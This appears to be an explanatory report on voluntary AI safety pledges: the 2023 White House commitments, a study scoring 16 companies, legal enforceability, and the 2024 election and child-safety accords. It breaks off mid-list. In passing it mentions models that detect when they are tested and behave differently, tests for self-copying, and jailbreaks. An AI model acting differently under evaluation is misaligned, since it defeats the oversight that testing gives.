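# Voluntary AI safety commitments by companies, and whether they were kept

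## What a voluntary AI commitment is and what can make it bind

A voluntary AI commitment, or pledge, is a company's public promise, not required by law, about how it will develop or use artificial intelligence. Almost no pledge carries a penalty if the company breaks it. Pledges became a regular tool of AI policy in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed on a list of safety measures with the Biden administration. Later pledges have covered dangerous capabilities, election deepfakes, child safety and outside audits.

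Most companies that make these promises are AI developers, meaning they train the most capable models, but others, such as Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir, also signed the 2023 pledge. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes why both companies and governments like the arrangement. Companies can try different ways of meeting a goal, and one promise can span countries whose laws differ. The same flexibility lets a company decline to sign, sign and do nothing, do part of what it promised, or do it in a way that nobody can verify. Meanwhile, a signature may give the public the impression that something has changed.

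### Who promises what to whom

Companies negotiate some pledges with a government, including the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments of May 2024, and the White House Accord, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The government applies pressure, provides a public platform, and usually helps write the text, but it does not necessarily decide what counts as compliance. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the 2026 accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

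Companies also make accords with one another, often through a trade body. In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance of China released pledges by 17 Chinese AI companies, which it updated in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Accords are attractive because a company will spend money on safety more readily if its rivals do too. But a signatory that catches a rival cheating can do little except complain or leave.

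The remaining kind is a company's own published policy, which the company writes and can change alone. This kind overlaps with negotiated pledges, because at Seoul the companies promised governments that they would each publish such a policy. Much of what a company promised there is therefore in a document that it controls.

### The working vocabulary

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Definitions vary, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also counts agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) and robots built on such models, so a pledge about "frontier AI" may cover more than one about "frontier models". *Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model, so many pledges include promises to protect them from theft.

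A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, what level of capability prompts it to act, and what it then does. The evaluation organisation METR traces the idea to 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a framework by December 2025. The level at which a company promises to act is called a *capability threshold*. Anthropic's policy at that time set one at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's policy had two thresholds. A model that reached "High" needed adequate safeguards before release, and one that reached "Critical" also needed them during development. Most thresholds are verbal descriptions, and Bengio and colleagues note that the frameworks typically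 lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation or nuclear power.

A *system card*, or model card, is a report that a developer publishes with a model, covering its abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. System cards have become the main way developers disclose this information, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). *Red-teaming* means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its flaws. Unlike a fixed test, a red team can adapt its attacks to the system it is testing. But it can still miss flaws, especially if it has little time or access, so finding none does not show that the system has none.

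An *external evaluator* is an organisation outside the company that tests its models or audits its safety controls. METR and Apollo Research are known for testing models, while an accounting or law firm might be better placed to check whether a company followed its own procedures. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists both kinds of organisation as possible reviewers and considers pairing them.

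### Why a pledge is usually not a contract

In common-law countries such as the United States and Britain, courts generally enforce a promise as a contract only if the other side gave something in return, the terms are definite enough to apply, and the parties meant to be legally bound. Pledges tend to fail on each count. The government usually gives nothing in return. The wording is vague, and the law firm Kelley Drye, in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, points to the "wiggle room" in words like "developing" and "prioritizing" in the 2023 text. Calling a promise voluntary also suggests that nobody intended a legal duty.

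The texts of the commitments also provide no remedy if a company breaks them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) found no enforcement or compliance mechanism in the 2023 announcement. Three years later President Trump called the new accord "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) pointed out that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

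It is also hard to find someone who could sue over a broken commitment. A member of the public who has never dealt with the company has no contract with it. American courts sometimes protect people who reasonably relied on a promise and suffered a loss as a result, but someone harmed by an untested model would struggle to show that they had acted on a promise in a press release.

### What can still give it force

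Reputation is the one pressure that applies to every pledge. A company that publicly breaks its word may lose customers, staff and the goodwill of regulators, and Homewood and colleagues think a company that invites outside reviewers may build a better reputation over time. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), by contrast, rates accountability under the leading developers' pledges as failing, because companies report on themselves, revise their promises unilaterally and face rivals who can undercut them by spending less on safety. It cites OpenAI's 2024 decision to dissolve its "superalignment" team, which worked on how to control AI more capable than people. Senior safety researchers left, and no accountability mechanism took effect. The paper goes too far in calling self-reporting the *sole* mechanism, since outside evaluators test some models. But those tests don't check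 whether a company has kept its promises, and a broken promise can only damage a company's reputation if somebody notices it.

A customer can make the promise more binding by copying it into a purchase agreement, which adds payment, a definite text and a remedy such as cancellation or damages. A government can do the same through procurement, by refusing to buy from a developer that has no safety framework or outside test results. But only the buyer can enforce the clause, and a business buying a chatbot may care much more about outages and confidential data than about biological weapons.

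Consumer-protection law does not need a contract at all. In the United States the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) set out a test with three parts:

- there is a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead;
- the consumer whom it would mislead is acting reasonably in the circumstances;
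- the point is "material", meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

The agency presumes that express claims are material, and also treats claims that significantly involve safety as material. It generally does not pursue "puffing", which is obvious exaggeration that ordinary buyers do not take seriously.

Kelley Drye applied this reasoning to the 2023 pledge. Executives had affirmed the promises at the White House, and some companies repeated them on their websites. The FTC considers the net impression a promise gives to an ordinary consumer, "not to a contracts lawyer", so loose drafting is only a partial defence. The agency had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two programmes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. The FTC has also warned companies that sell access to AI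 models to keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", according to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*.

The theory is sound within limits, but those precedents mostly concern privacy, where the consumer's own data is at stake. It is less clear whether a promise to test for catastrophic risks affects anyone's choice of chatbot, even with a presumption in the agency's favour. A promise is also harder to challenge than a claim about the present such as "we test every model", which is either true or false, because a company that said "we will" can reply that it meant it and later changed its mind. As Kelley Drye concedes, most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges have had few chances to test the approach. The agency still uses the same framework for AI. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026)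 reported that the FTC applied the three-part test in a proposed statement on AI companies that build undisclosed ideological aims into their models. The states have nearly identical powers, so enforcement does not depend on the FTC alone.

Securities law protects investors. Here too, general talk about safety and responsibility often counts as puffery, but a court can test a claim that uses a defined term. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) illustrates this with a case about driverless cars. Investors sued General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise after a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her roughly 20 feet. Executives had described the cars as "fully driverless" and as having "Level 4 autonomy". In March 2025 the court held that "fully driverless" was not actionable, since reasonable investors would take it to mean only that no safety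 driver sat in the car. It treated "Level 4" differently because an engineering standard defines the term. The court also compared what Cruise had told the public about the accident with what it had to tell regulators, and found the two different enough for key claims to proceed.

An AI developer's statement that it "takes safety seriously" is like calling a car "fully driverless", while a statement that its model stayed below a named capability threshold is closer to calling the car "Level 4". Unfortunately, this gives companies a reason to be vague, and Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, advise that plain, non-technical language is safer in public statements.

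Finally, legislators can write a pledge into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and bars misleading statements about compliance (Fortune, 2026). A pledge can also gain legal force more slowly. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes how promised practices can become industry best practice, which a court hearing a negligence case may then use to judge whether a company took reasonable care. The court could apply that standard even to a company that never signed the pledge.

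### Three questions about follow-through

Follow-through means more than doing what one said. It takes three questions to judge it.

We can only check whether a company kept a promise if the promise is specific enough. Most of the eight 2023 commitments were not, so Wang and colleagues broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators before scoring the companies. They split one promise, to empower trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children, into four questions. Even then, "does the company advance AI safety research?" is a low bar, because a company could earn a yes with little research or poor research.

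**Can outsiders see whether a promise was kept?** A company may keep a promise without publishing any evidence. In the scoring by Wang and colleagues, a zero means that they did not find enough public evidence, which does not prove a breach. Companies sometimes have good reason to withhold details, since a full account of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief. Homewood and colleagues point out that even directors, senior managers and staff on other projects may be unable to tell whether the company follows its own framework. They propose a review by an independent party, which by May 2025 only Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had committed to commission. Such reviews cost money and can expose secrets, though banks and cloud providers accept both problems. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues still found that outside assessments of compliance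 were limited and that no standardised audits existed.

All twelve frameworks that METR examined allow for updates. This is sensible while the science is young, but it lets companies drop tests as well as improve them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that campaigns for binding federal rules, says that within two years all three of the top developers either retreated from their own safety promises or found a way around them. A company that deletes a promise before doing what it prohibited has not, strictly speaking, broken it. So it matters when a promise changed, and whether the company announced the change before it needed it.

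The answer to all three questions can be yes even if the promise is a poor one. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance, which is whether the company followed its framework, from adequacy, which is whether the framework would keep the risk acceptable, and a company can do very well on compliance by promising very little.

### A vague promise, rewritten

Suppose an invented developer, Norvale, announces, "We will test our models before release." Almost any conduct would satisfy this commitment, even having an employee spend an afternoon asking the new chatbot trivia questions.

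Norvale could say that its promise covers only its flagship model, or it could call an early launch a "preview" and not a release. So the promise becomes "We will test every model that we train or retrain before anyone outside Norvale can use it." The July 2023 commitments also had limited scope. Where they mentioned particular models, they covered only those more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, as Davis Wright Tremaine noted, so a model that only matched its best rival was not covered.

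Norvale now specifies that it will test whether the model helps untrained people make a biological weapon and whether it can break into a defended computer network unaided. In the weapons test, one group of volunteers does harmless stand-in tasks with the model and another does them with only an internet search. Norvale publishes in advance how far the first group must outperform the second for the model to fail. The model fails the network test if it breaks in once. Norvale switches off the model's safeguards for both tests, because a model that refuses to answer may look less capable than it is. The original sentence also set no consequence for failing, so Norvale could have tested the model, found it dangerous and released it the next day without breaking its promise.

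An evaluator with no financial stake in Norvale runs the tests and finishes at least 14 days before release. The evaluator must test the final version, since an earlier one may be weaker. To confirm that the tested version is the one released, the evaluator records a digital fingerprint of its weights and compares it with the released model's.

*Published where?* Norvale puts the results in a system card on its website on the day of release, and the evaluator posts its own account on its own site. One more line covers changes of mind. The promise now reads:

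> Before anyone outside Norvale can use a model we have trained or retrained, an independent evaluator, which we will name in advance, will run our published weapons and network tests on the final version with its safeguards off. The evaluator will finish at least 14 days before release. If the model fails either test, we will not release it until the evaluator confirms that our safeguards block the dangerous use. On release day, we will publish the results in the system card, and the evaluator will publish its own account, including whether the fingerprints match. Any change to this promise or the tests will take effect 90 days after we announce it, and earlier versions will stay online.

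An outsider can now check the promise by reading two documents and counting the days between the evaluation and the launch. If the system card is missing, or the evaluator finished three days before launch, Norvale broke the promise. The outsider no longer has to take Norvale's word for everything, but still has to trust the evaluator on the fingerprint and on what happened in the tests.

The new version is the kind of promise Wang and colleagues ask for, because it sets a specific goal and states what evidence would show that the company met it. A cautious securities lawyer would strike it out. A better objection is that tests become outdated. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so a company tied for years to an old test could keep its promise exactly and learn nothing from it. The 90-day clause is meant to address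 this by letting Norvale replace an outdated test, provided it does so publicly and before the next model is ready.

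## 2023: The eight White House commitments and how 16 companies scored on them

In July 2023 the United States had no general law on AI. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, two federal agencies had asked the public for advice on AI governance, the FTC was working on rules and enforcement, and the White House had announced steps towards a national AI strategy that May. None of these efforts specified what developers had to do before releasing a model. Voluntary pledges did not need a vote in Congress, so Biden administration officials drew up a list of them in consultation with technology executives.

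Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments on 21 July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple brought the total to 16 in July 2024. The companies have different kinds of businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models, while Nvidia mostly sells chips and Scale AI mostly supplies data and testing to other developers.

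Common Dreams (2023) reported that campaigners welcomed the pledge but still asked for a law. In *White House Announces New Voluntary Commitments from Leading A.I. Companies*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a digital-rights group, called on Congress and regulators to set enforceable rules. The administration itself called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

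### The eight promises

The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, groups the promises under safety (1 and 2), security (3 and 4) and trust (5 to 8). The companies agreed to:

1. Red-team their models, using both their own staff and independent experts. The tests should give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the use of tools and physical systems, a model's ability to copy itself, and societal risks such as bias.
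2. Work towards sharing information with governments and each other about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. Each company would set up or join a forum for common standards.
3. Invest in protecting unreleased model weights. This meant limiting access to staff who need it, running a programme to detect insider threats, and keeping the weights in a secure environment.
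4. Reward outsiders who report flaws, through bounties, contests or prizes, or by adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme.
5. Develop and deploy watermarks or provenance data (a record of where a file came from) for AI-generated sound and images, with tools for checking whether a file came from their system.
6. Publish a report on every significant new model, covering its capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, safety tests and effects on society.
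7. Prioritise research on societal risks. Under this heading they also promised to empower trust and safety teams, advance privacy and protect children.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, support training for students and workers, and help citizens understand the technology.

Some of these commitments are fairly easy to check, such as whether a company runs a bounty programme that covers its models. Others are nearly impossible to break, because almost any activity counts as working towards information sharing or advancing privacy. None of the eight specifies how much work is required, so a company could satisfy the first with either a week or a year of red-teaming.

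The introduction also makes the commitments sound stronger than they are. It describes a duty to test systems for biological, cyber and societal risks and to publish the results. But under the sixth commitment, companies need to publish tests of dangerous capabilities only as far as is responsible. That exception is sensible, since a detailed account of the information a model can give about pathogens could do harm, but each company decides how much to withhold.

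The third promise responded to the fear that China and other adversaries might try to steal leading companies' models. American officials, including the head of the National Security Agency, had warned of this, according to *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. The government had already briefed the main AI labs on cybersecurity.

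### Which models, and for how long

A scope clause limits the five commitments that mention particular models, which cover red-teaming, model weights, bounties, watermarks and public reports. It does not apply to the other three.

In July 2023 the clause covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier, so it covered no model on sale at the time. The word "current" is ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the clause covered most new flagship models within a couple of years, because they outperformed GPT-4. If it means the frontier at each model's release, the clause covers only models that beat every rival on the day they come out.

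The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, compared new models with the company's own most advanced model instead of the industry frontier. This suited the new signatories because few of them were likely to overtake OpenAI. The commitments now covered any new Cohere model that beat Cohere's previous best, even if it lagged far behind GPT-4. But a company could still release a model cheaper and weaker than its best one to millions of people without having to red-team it or report on it.

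The later text is softer in other ways. It adds that companies' responsibilities depend on their role in developing AI, that red-teaming should be consistent with privacy laws and contractual obligations, and that the listed dangers deserve attention "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". These additions make sense for a company like Salesforce, which sells business software, but any September signatory could cite them as a reason to skip a test.

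Both texts say that companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. They do not specify whose regulations count, how much overlap is enough, or who decides. This expiry clause made sense in 2023, when the administration expected to replace the pledge with law, but it also gave the companies a mild reason to prefer no law or a weak one.

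### The first anniversary

Journalists were the first to check whether companies had kept the commitments. In July 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each promise, and all but Inflection replied. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* summarises Heikkilä's verdict as welcome progress "with big caveats". Heikkilä found that companies were doing more red-teaming and watermarking and had invested in safety research, but found less evidence of progress on information sharing, reporting of flaws by outsiders and public reporting. It was also hard to tell how much of the progress was due to the pledge. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* had noted in 2023 that the companies might be following most of the list anyway.

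*AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, was harsher. It relied largely on Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI labs' safety practices. Stein-Perlman thought most companies technically met most commitments, but often weakly. The bounty programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a test named in the first commitment. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

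Transformer also repeated a Washington Post report that OpenAI had squeezed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week. According to a whistleblower, staff planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. Even if this is true, OpenAI arguably kept the first commitment, because it sets no minimum amount of testing.

These reviews covered only a few companies and relied heavily on what the companies and their critics told reporters. Nobody had yet checked every signatory against all eight commitments.

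### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the commitments in 2025. They used 30 indicators that follow the wording of the commitments, with two to seven for each commitment. A company received one point for an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise.

The researchers collected evidence published up to 31 December 2024. For each company they read blog posts, research papers, model cards, bug bounty pages and safety frameworks, then used the AI search engine Perplexity to look for anything they had missed. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship at the end of 2024, which left unsettled the question of which models the commitments covered.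 For Microsoft, they used Phi-4, a small model that the July wording might not cover at all.

Two of the authors independently scored all 480 pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people guessing at random on a yes-or-no question would agree about half the time. They attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous commitments. If two careful readers with the same documents differed on almost a quarter of the answers, the public is unlikely to agree on who kept the pledge.

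OpenAI's score for protecting model weights shows how the method works. The third commitment has three indicators:

- *Does the company protect the weights with specific security measures?* OpenAI stated that it had built a secure research environment dedicated to model security. One point.
- *Does it limit access to the weights to staff who need it?* OpenAI described a system for controlling access. One point.
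- *Does it run a programme to detect insider threats?* The scorers found no evidence of one. Zero.

Anthropic also scored two points out of three, or 66.7%, but in a different way. It was the only company to disclose an insider risk programme, but it did not say specifically that it limited access to the weights. The scorers gave no points for general good practice. Cohere, for example, said that only authorised employees could reach its cloud infrastructure, and it got zero because cloud infrastructure is not the same as model weights. Nobody tested whether a thief could get into any of these systems.

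OpenAI's two points counted toward its overall total of 25 out of 30, or 83.3%. Every indicator counts equally, so commitments with more indicators carry more weight. Public reporting has seven indicators and bounties have two, so a company gains far more from thorough model documentation than from paying outsiders to find flaws.

### The scores

| Company | Signed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% |
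| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 67% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 50% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 37% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | 37% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | 37% |
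| Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13% |

The average score was 53.3% in the results of the final paper by Wang and colleagues, and its abstract rounds this up to 54%. The abstract on the journal's web page still gives the 52% from an earlier version, but these differences are too small to matter.

The six top scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership itself earned points for information sharing, but on two indicators at most, which accounts for about 7 percentage points of the 34-point gap. The July 2023 signatories also did much better than the September group, averaging 69.0% to the latter's 44.6%. Having two more months to act hardly explains that difference, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted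 the first group's business better. Apple came last, but this is less damning because it had only five months between signing and the cut-off.

Scores varied even more by commitment:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
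| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Model weight security | 3 | 17% |

Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on model weight security: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. Only 17% is consistent with the paper's reported scores, which include eleven zeros and none above two-thirds. The higher figure appears to come from giving Palantir full marks by default because the company does not train frontier models.

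All 16 companies reported what their models could do, information they also use to sell those models. All 16 also belonged to a forum on safety standards, because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute direct access to their models. They were also the only companies whose red-teaming covered every listed risk. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered a trust and safety team. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

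### How far to trust the scores

The study measures what companies disclosed, and they may have done more or less than that. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about their models, so they never promised to publish the evidence used to score them on most of the commitments.

Wang and colleagues accept this, but argue that it is fair to judge the companies on what the public can see, because the companies made these promises with great publicity and have spoken in favour of transparency. They add that most companies could reveal more without putting themselves at a disadvantage. Even on model weights, where some secrecy is justified, they note that at least one company met each of the three indicators. Anthropic, for example, has disclosed that it has an insider risk programme, and IBM presumably could do the same.

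This is a good reason to demand more disclosure, but the finding on model weights is best read as showing only that eleven companies gave the public no adequate evidence. Even that is a bad result about a year and a half after officials warned about theft.

Public documents can also make a company look better than it is. OpenAI lost no points on bounties, yet Stein-Perlman had complained in July 2024 that its programme excluded problems with its models. The terms might have changed by December, or Wang and colleagues might have interpreted them differently. Meta earned its child-protection point by working with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues knew about the encryption but credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard. They also excluded press reports, so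 the story about GPT-4o's one week of testing could not have lowered OpenAI's score.

Some promises fit some companies poorly, which also distorts the scores. Eight of the 16 companies had nothing to watermark because their flagship models did not generate audio or images, yet the study gave each of them all four watermarking points. Without those four points, Inflection's score falls from 11 to 7 out of the remaining 26, or 27%. The study mostly did the opposite for model weights, giving zero to companies that largely do not develop models because they did not describe how they protect weights. The model-weight promise also fits Meta awkwardly, because it protected weights only until release and Meta gives away the weights of its Llama models.

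These problems affect the ranking more than the average. Removing the watermarking questions for the eight companies they did not apply to lowers the overall average from 53.3% to 50%. Either way, about a year and a half after most of them signed, the companies had published adequate evidence for roughly half of what they promised. The difference between Salesforce at 50% and Cohere at 43% is only two indicators, too small to mean much.

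The study also cannot show whether the pledge changed anything, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison with companies that never signed. A developer that was already red-teaming its models in 2022 gets the same point as one that started because of the White House. This may be the most important gap, since a pledge that only lists what companies already do does no good, however well they score.

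### What the authors recommend

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations to governments that negotiate such commitments. The commitments should be precise about the goal and the evidence. They should be targeted, so that each company promises things relevant to its place in the supply chain. And they should allow public verification, for example through a report six months after signing that lists what the company did about each promise and which of those actions it would not have taken otherwise.

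The last of these, a six-month report, is the easiest and probably the most useful. It would have given the researchers much of the information they spent their time searching for, and shown where companies and outsiders define success differently. Several companies did publish accounts of their progress, and the researchers disagreed with some of them. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce took credit for a bug bounty programme without specifying that it covered Salesforce's AI systems. Requiring a report would have put such claims in one place for others to challenge, though it would not have stopped companies from making them.

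Matching the commitments to each company is harder. The September text already said that companies play different roles, but it left each company to decide what its role meant for its commitments. Separate lists would fix this, but they would require negotiating with every signatory over what to leave out.

### After the Biden administration

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The commitments survived because they were promises the companies had made, not requirements of an order. But the administration that had asked for them had left office, including the official most likely to check on the companies' progress. The Trump administration later negotiated its own pledge, the White House Accord of September 2026.

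The expiry clause has not clearly taken effect either. California's SB 53 now covers some of the same issues, such as published safety frameworks, but not watermarks or cancer research. A company could plausibly argue that the 2023 promises still stand, that some have lapsed, or that it never had to say whether they were still in force.

In March 2025 the watchdog group The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed several of its 2023 commitments from its website, including those on sharing information about risks and researching bias, as OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reported. After the removal became public, co-founder Jack Clark said that Anthropic still intended to honour its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website*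 (2025).

Deleting a web page about a commitment makes the commitment harder to check, though it does not break it. Wang and colleagues had singled out Anthropic's tracking page as a model for the industry because it listed every commitment the company had made and what it had done about each. Anthropic still publishes a page on how it is meeting its voluntary commitments, last updated on 23 July 2026. The page now groups the material by area of focus because, Anthropic says, the commitments overlap, so readers who want to check the eight from 2023 have to work out which material applies to each.

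## 2024: Pledges on elections, child safety and sexual deepfakes

The eight White House commitments covered risks ranging from biological weapons to bias. In 2024, companies signed three narrower pledges, each addressing one kind of harm: fake election content, AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and sexual images of people who had not consented to them.

### The Munich accord on elections

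On 16 February 2024, in a year when more than 40 countries were due to vote, 20 companies signed an accord on deceptive AI at the Munich Security Conference. The number later rose to 27. The conference's list, *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord*, includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with the platforms TikTok, Snap and Elon Musk's X. It does not include Apple, Musk's AI developer xAI or the image-generation company Midjourney.

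The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers convincing AI-made audio, video and images that fake what candidates or officials say or do, or that mislead people about when, where and how to vote. It excludes written text, such as a wrong polling date typed by a chatbot. It also excludes models meant for research or mainly for business customers.

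Signatories promised eight steps:

1. Develop ways to identify AI-made content, such as watermarks.
2. Assess their models for election risks.
3. Seek to detect deceptive content on their platforms.
4. Seek to respond to it appropriately.
5. Share tools and good practice with each other.
6. Tell the public what they are doing.
7. Consult civil society groups and academics.
8. Support public education.

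The sixth step suggests publishing policies or research updates but sets no date or format for a report. All eight steps ran only "through 2024".

When the accord was signed, PBS noted that its vague, non-binding terms had probably helped to attract such different companies. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wanted companies to promise to hold back risky tools such as text-to-video until adequate safeguards existed, but the accord contains nothing similar. Three months after the signing, CyberScoop reported that policymakers and researchers had still not seen enough concrete action.

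The fullest check is the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). The center, a law and policy institute at New York University, used three sets of company statements: replies to a letter Senator Mark Warner sent in May 2024, updates for the accord's website that September, and replies to its own request that December. It accepted every claim as true and rated each company's promises as met, partly met or not met, skipping those that didn't apply, such as content policies for the chip designer Arm.

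About 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, but fewer than half supplied an update for the website or answered the Brennan Center. On average, companies addressed 66.4% of the promises, or a little over five of the eight.

According to the review, the Brennan Center's own request received twelve replies. The published correspondence, which opens with Amazon's reply (Schrantz, 2025), contains replies from eleven signatories: Amazon, Arm, ElevenLabs, Gen, Google, Inflection, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI and TikTok. The remaining reply came from Palantir, which had not signed the accord and wrote only about the White House commitments. Inflection also wrote only about those commitments, and Amazon's reply does not mention elections. The correspondence contains no replies from Adobe, Anthropic, Meta, Snap or X. Some of the other signatories gave details. OpenAI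 estimated that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of five leading politicians in the month before the US election, and Microsoft said it had trained over three thousand people in more than 20 countries to deal with deepfakes.

The Brennan Center cited Google's account of its public education work as an example of good reporting. Google told Warner about its election information panels and a €25 million contribution to media literacy and fact-checking. The weak examples were about detection and industry cooperation. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but named no mechanism, and Stability AI reported little beyond its membership of an industry group on content authenticity.

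These ratings depend heavily on how much a company wrote. The Brennan Center's *Appendix* (2025) attributes 65.5% of the "not met" ratings to companies sending no report, and the rest to reports that skipped a promise. Google earned "met" for public education in its letter to Warner but only "partly met" for the same promise in its vaguer website update. The review therefore shows that many signatories neglected transparency, the one promise it could test directly, but not what they did about the other seven.

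The Brennan Center recommended that future accords specify what companies must report and how outsiders can verify it. Signatories would pay into a common fund for audits supervised by independent experts. Civil society groups would help write the accords, and journalists and academics would monitor the results. The audit fund would be the most useful of these changes, because auditors could check claims that the Brennan Center had to accept without verification. However, companies that ignore a questionnaire may also be unwilling to pay for audits.

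The elections went better than many people had feared. The Brennan Center knew of no direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed a major result. *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections* (Frazier, 2025) gives AI labs and public policy some of the credit. The accord may not have made the difference, since OpenAI might have refused those 250,000 requests without it. The promises ended with 2024, so they did not cover the American midterms of November 2026.

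### The child-safety principles

Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, organised the child-safety pledge with All Tech Is Human, a group that promotes responsible technology. Ten companies joined in April 2024, according to Thorn (2024): OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Stability AI, Mistral AI, Civitai (which hosts image models made by others) and Metaphysic (which makes AI video for film studios). Invoke, which sells image-generation software, followed in July. Apple, Midjourney and xAI did not sign.

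The companies promised to remove child sexual abuse material from their training data and report it to the authorities. They also promised to address the risk that a model trained on both innocent pictures of children and adult pornography can combine the two. They said they would test whether models can produce abuse images, make AI-generated images traceable, and remove "nudifiers" (tools that undress people in photographs) from platforms and search results.

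They also agreed to publish their progress regularly. Thorn recommended quarterly reports, but according to Portnoff, only Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic agreed to this, and the other eight agreed to report once a year. Thorn (2025) summarises the quarterly reports. In October 2024, Civitai and Metaphysic both reported no progress since July because they had other priorities, and Metaphysic had nothing to add in January either.

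Portnoff and Simpson (2025), in *Safety by Design*, then covered all eleven companies for the year to April 2025. Companies could answer a survey, link to a report they had already published, or do both. Several described concrete results:

- Google found abuse material in data it was preparing for training, and reported it.
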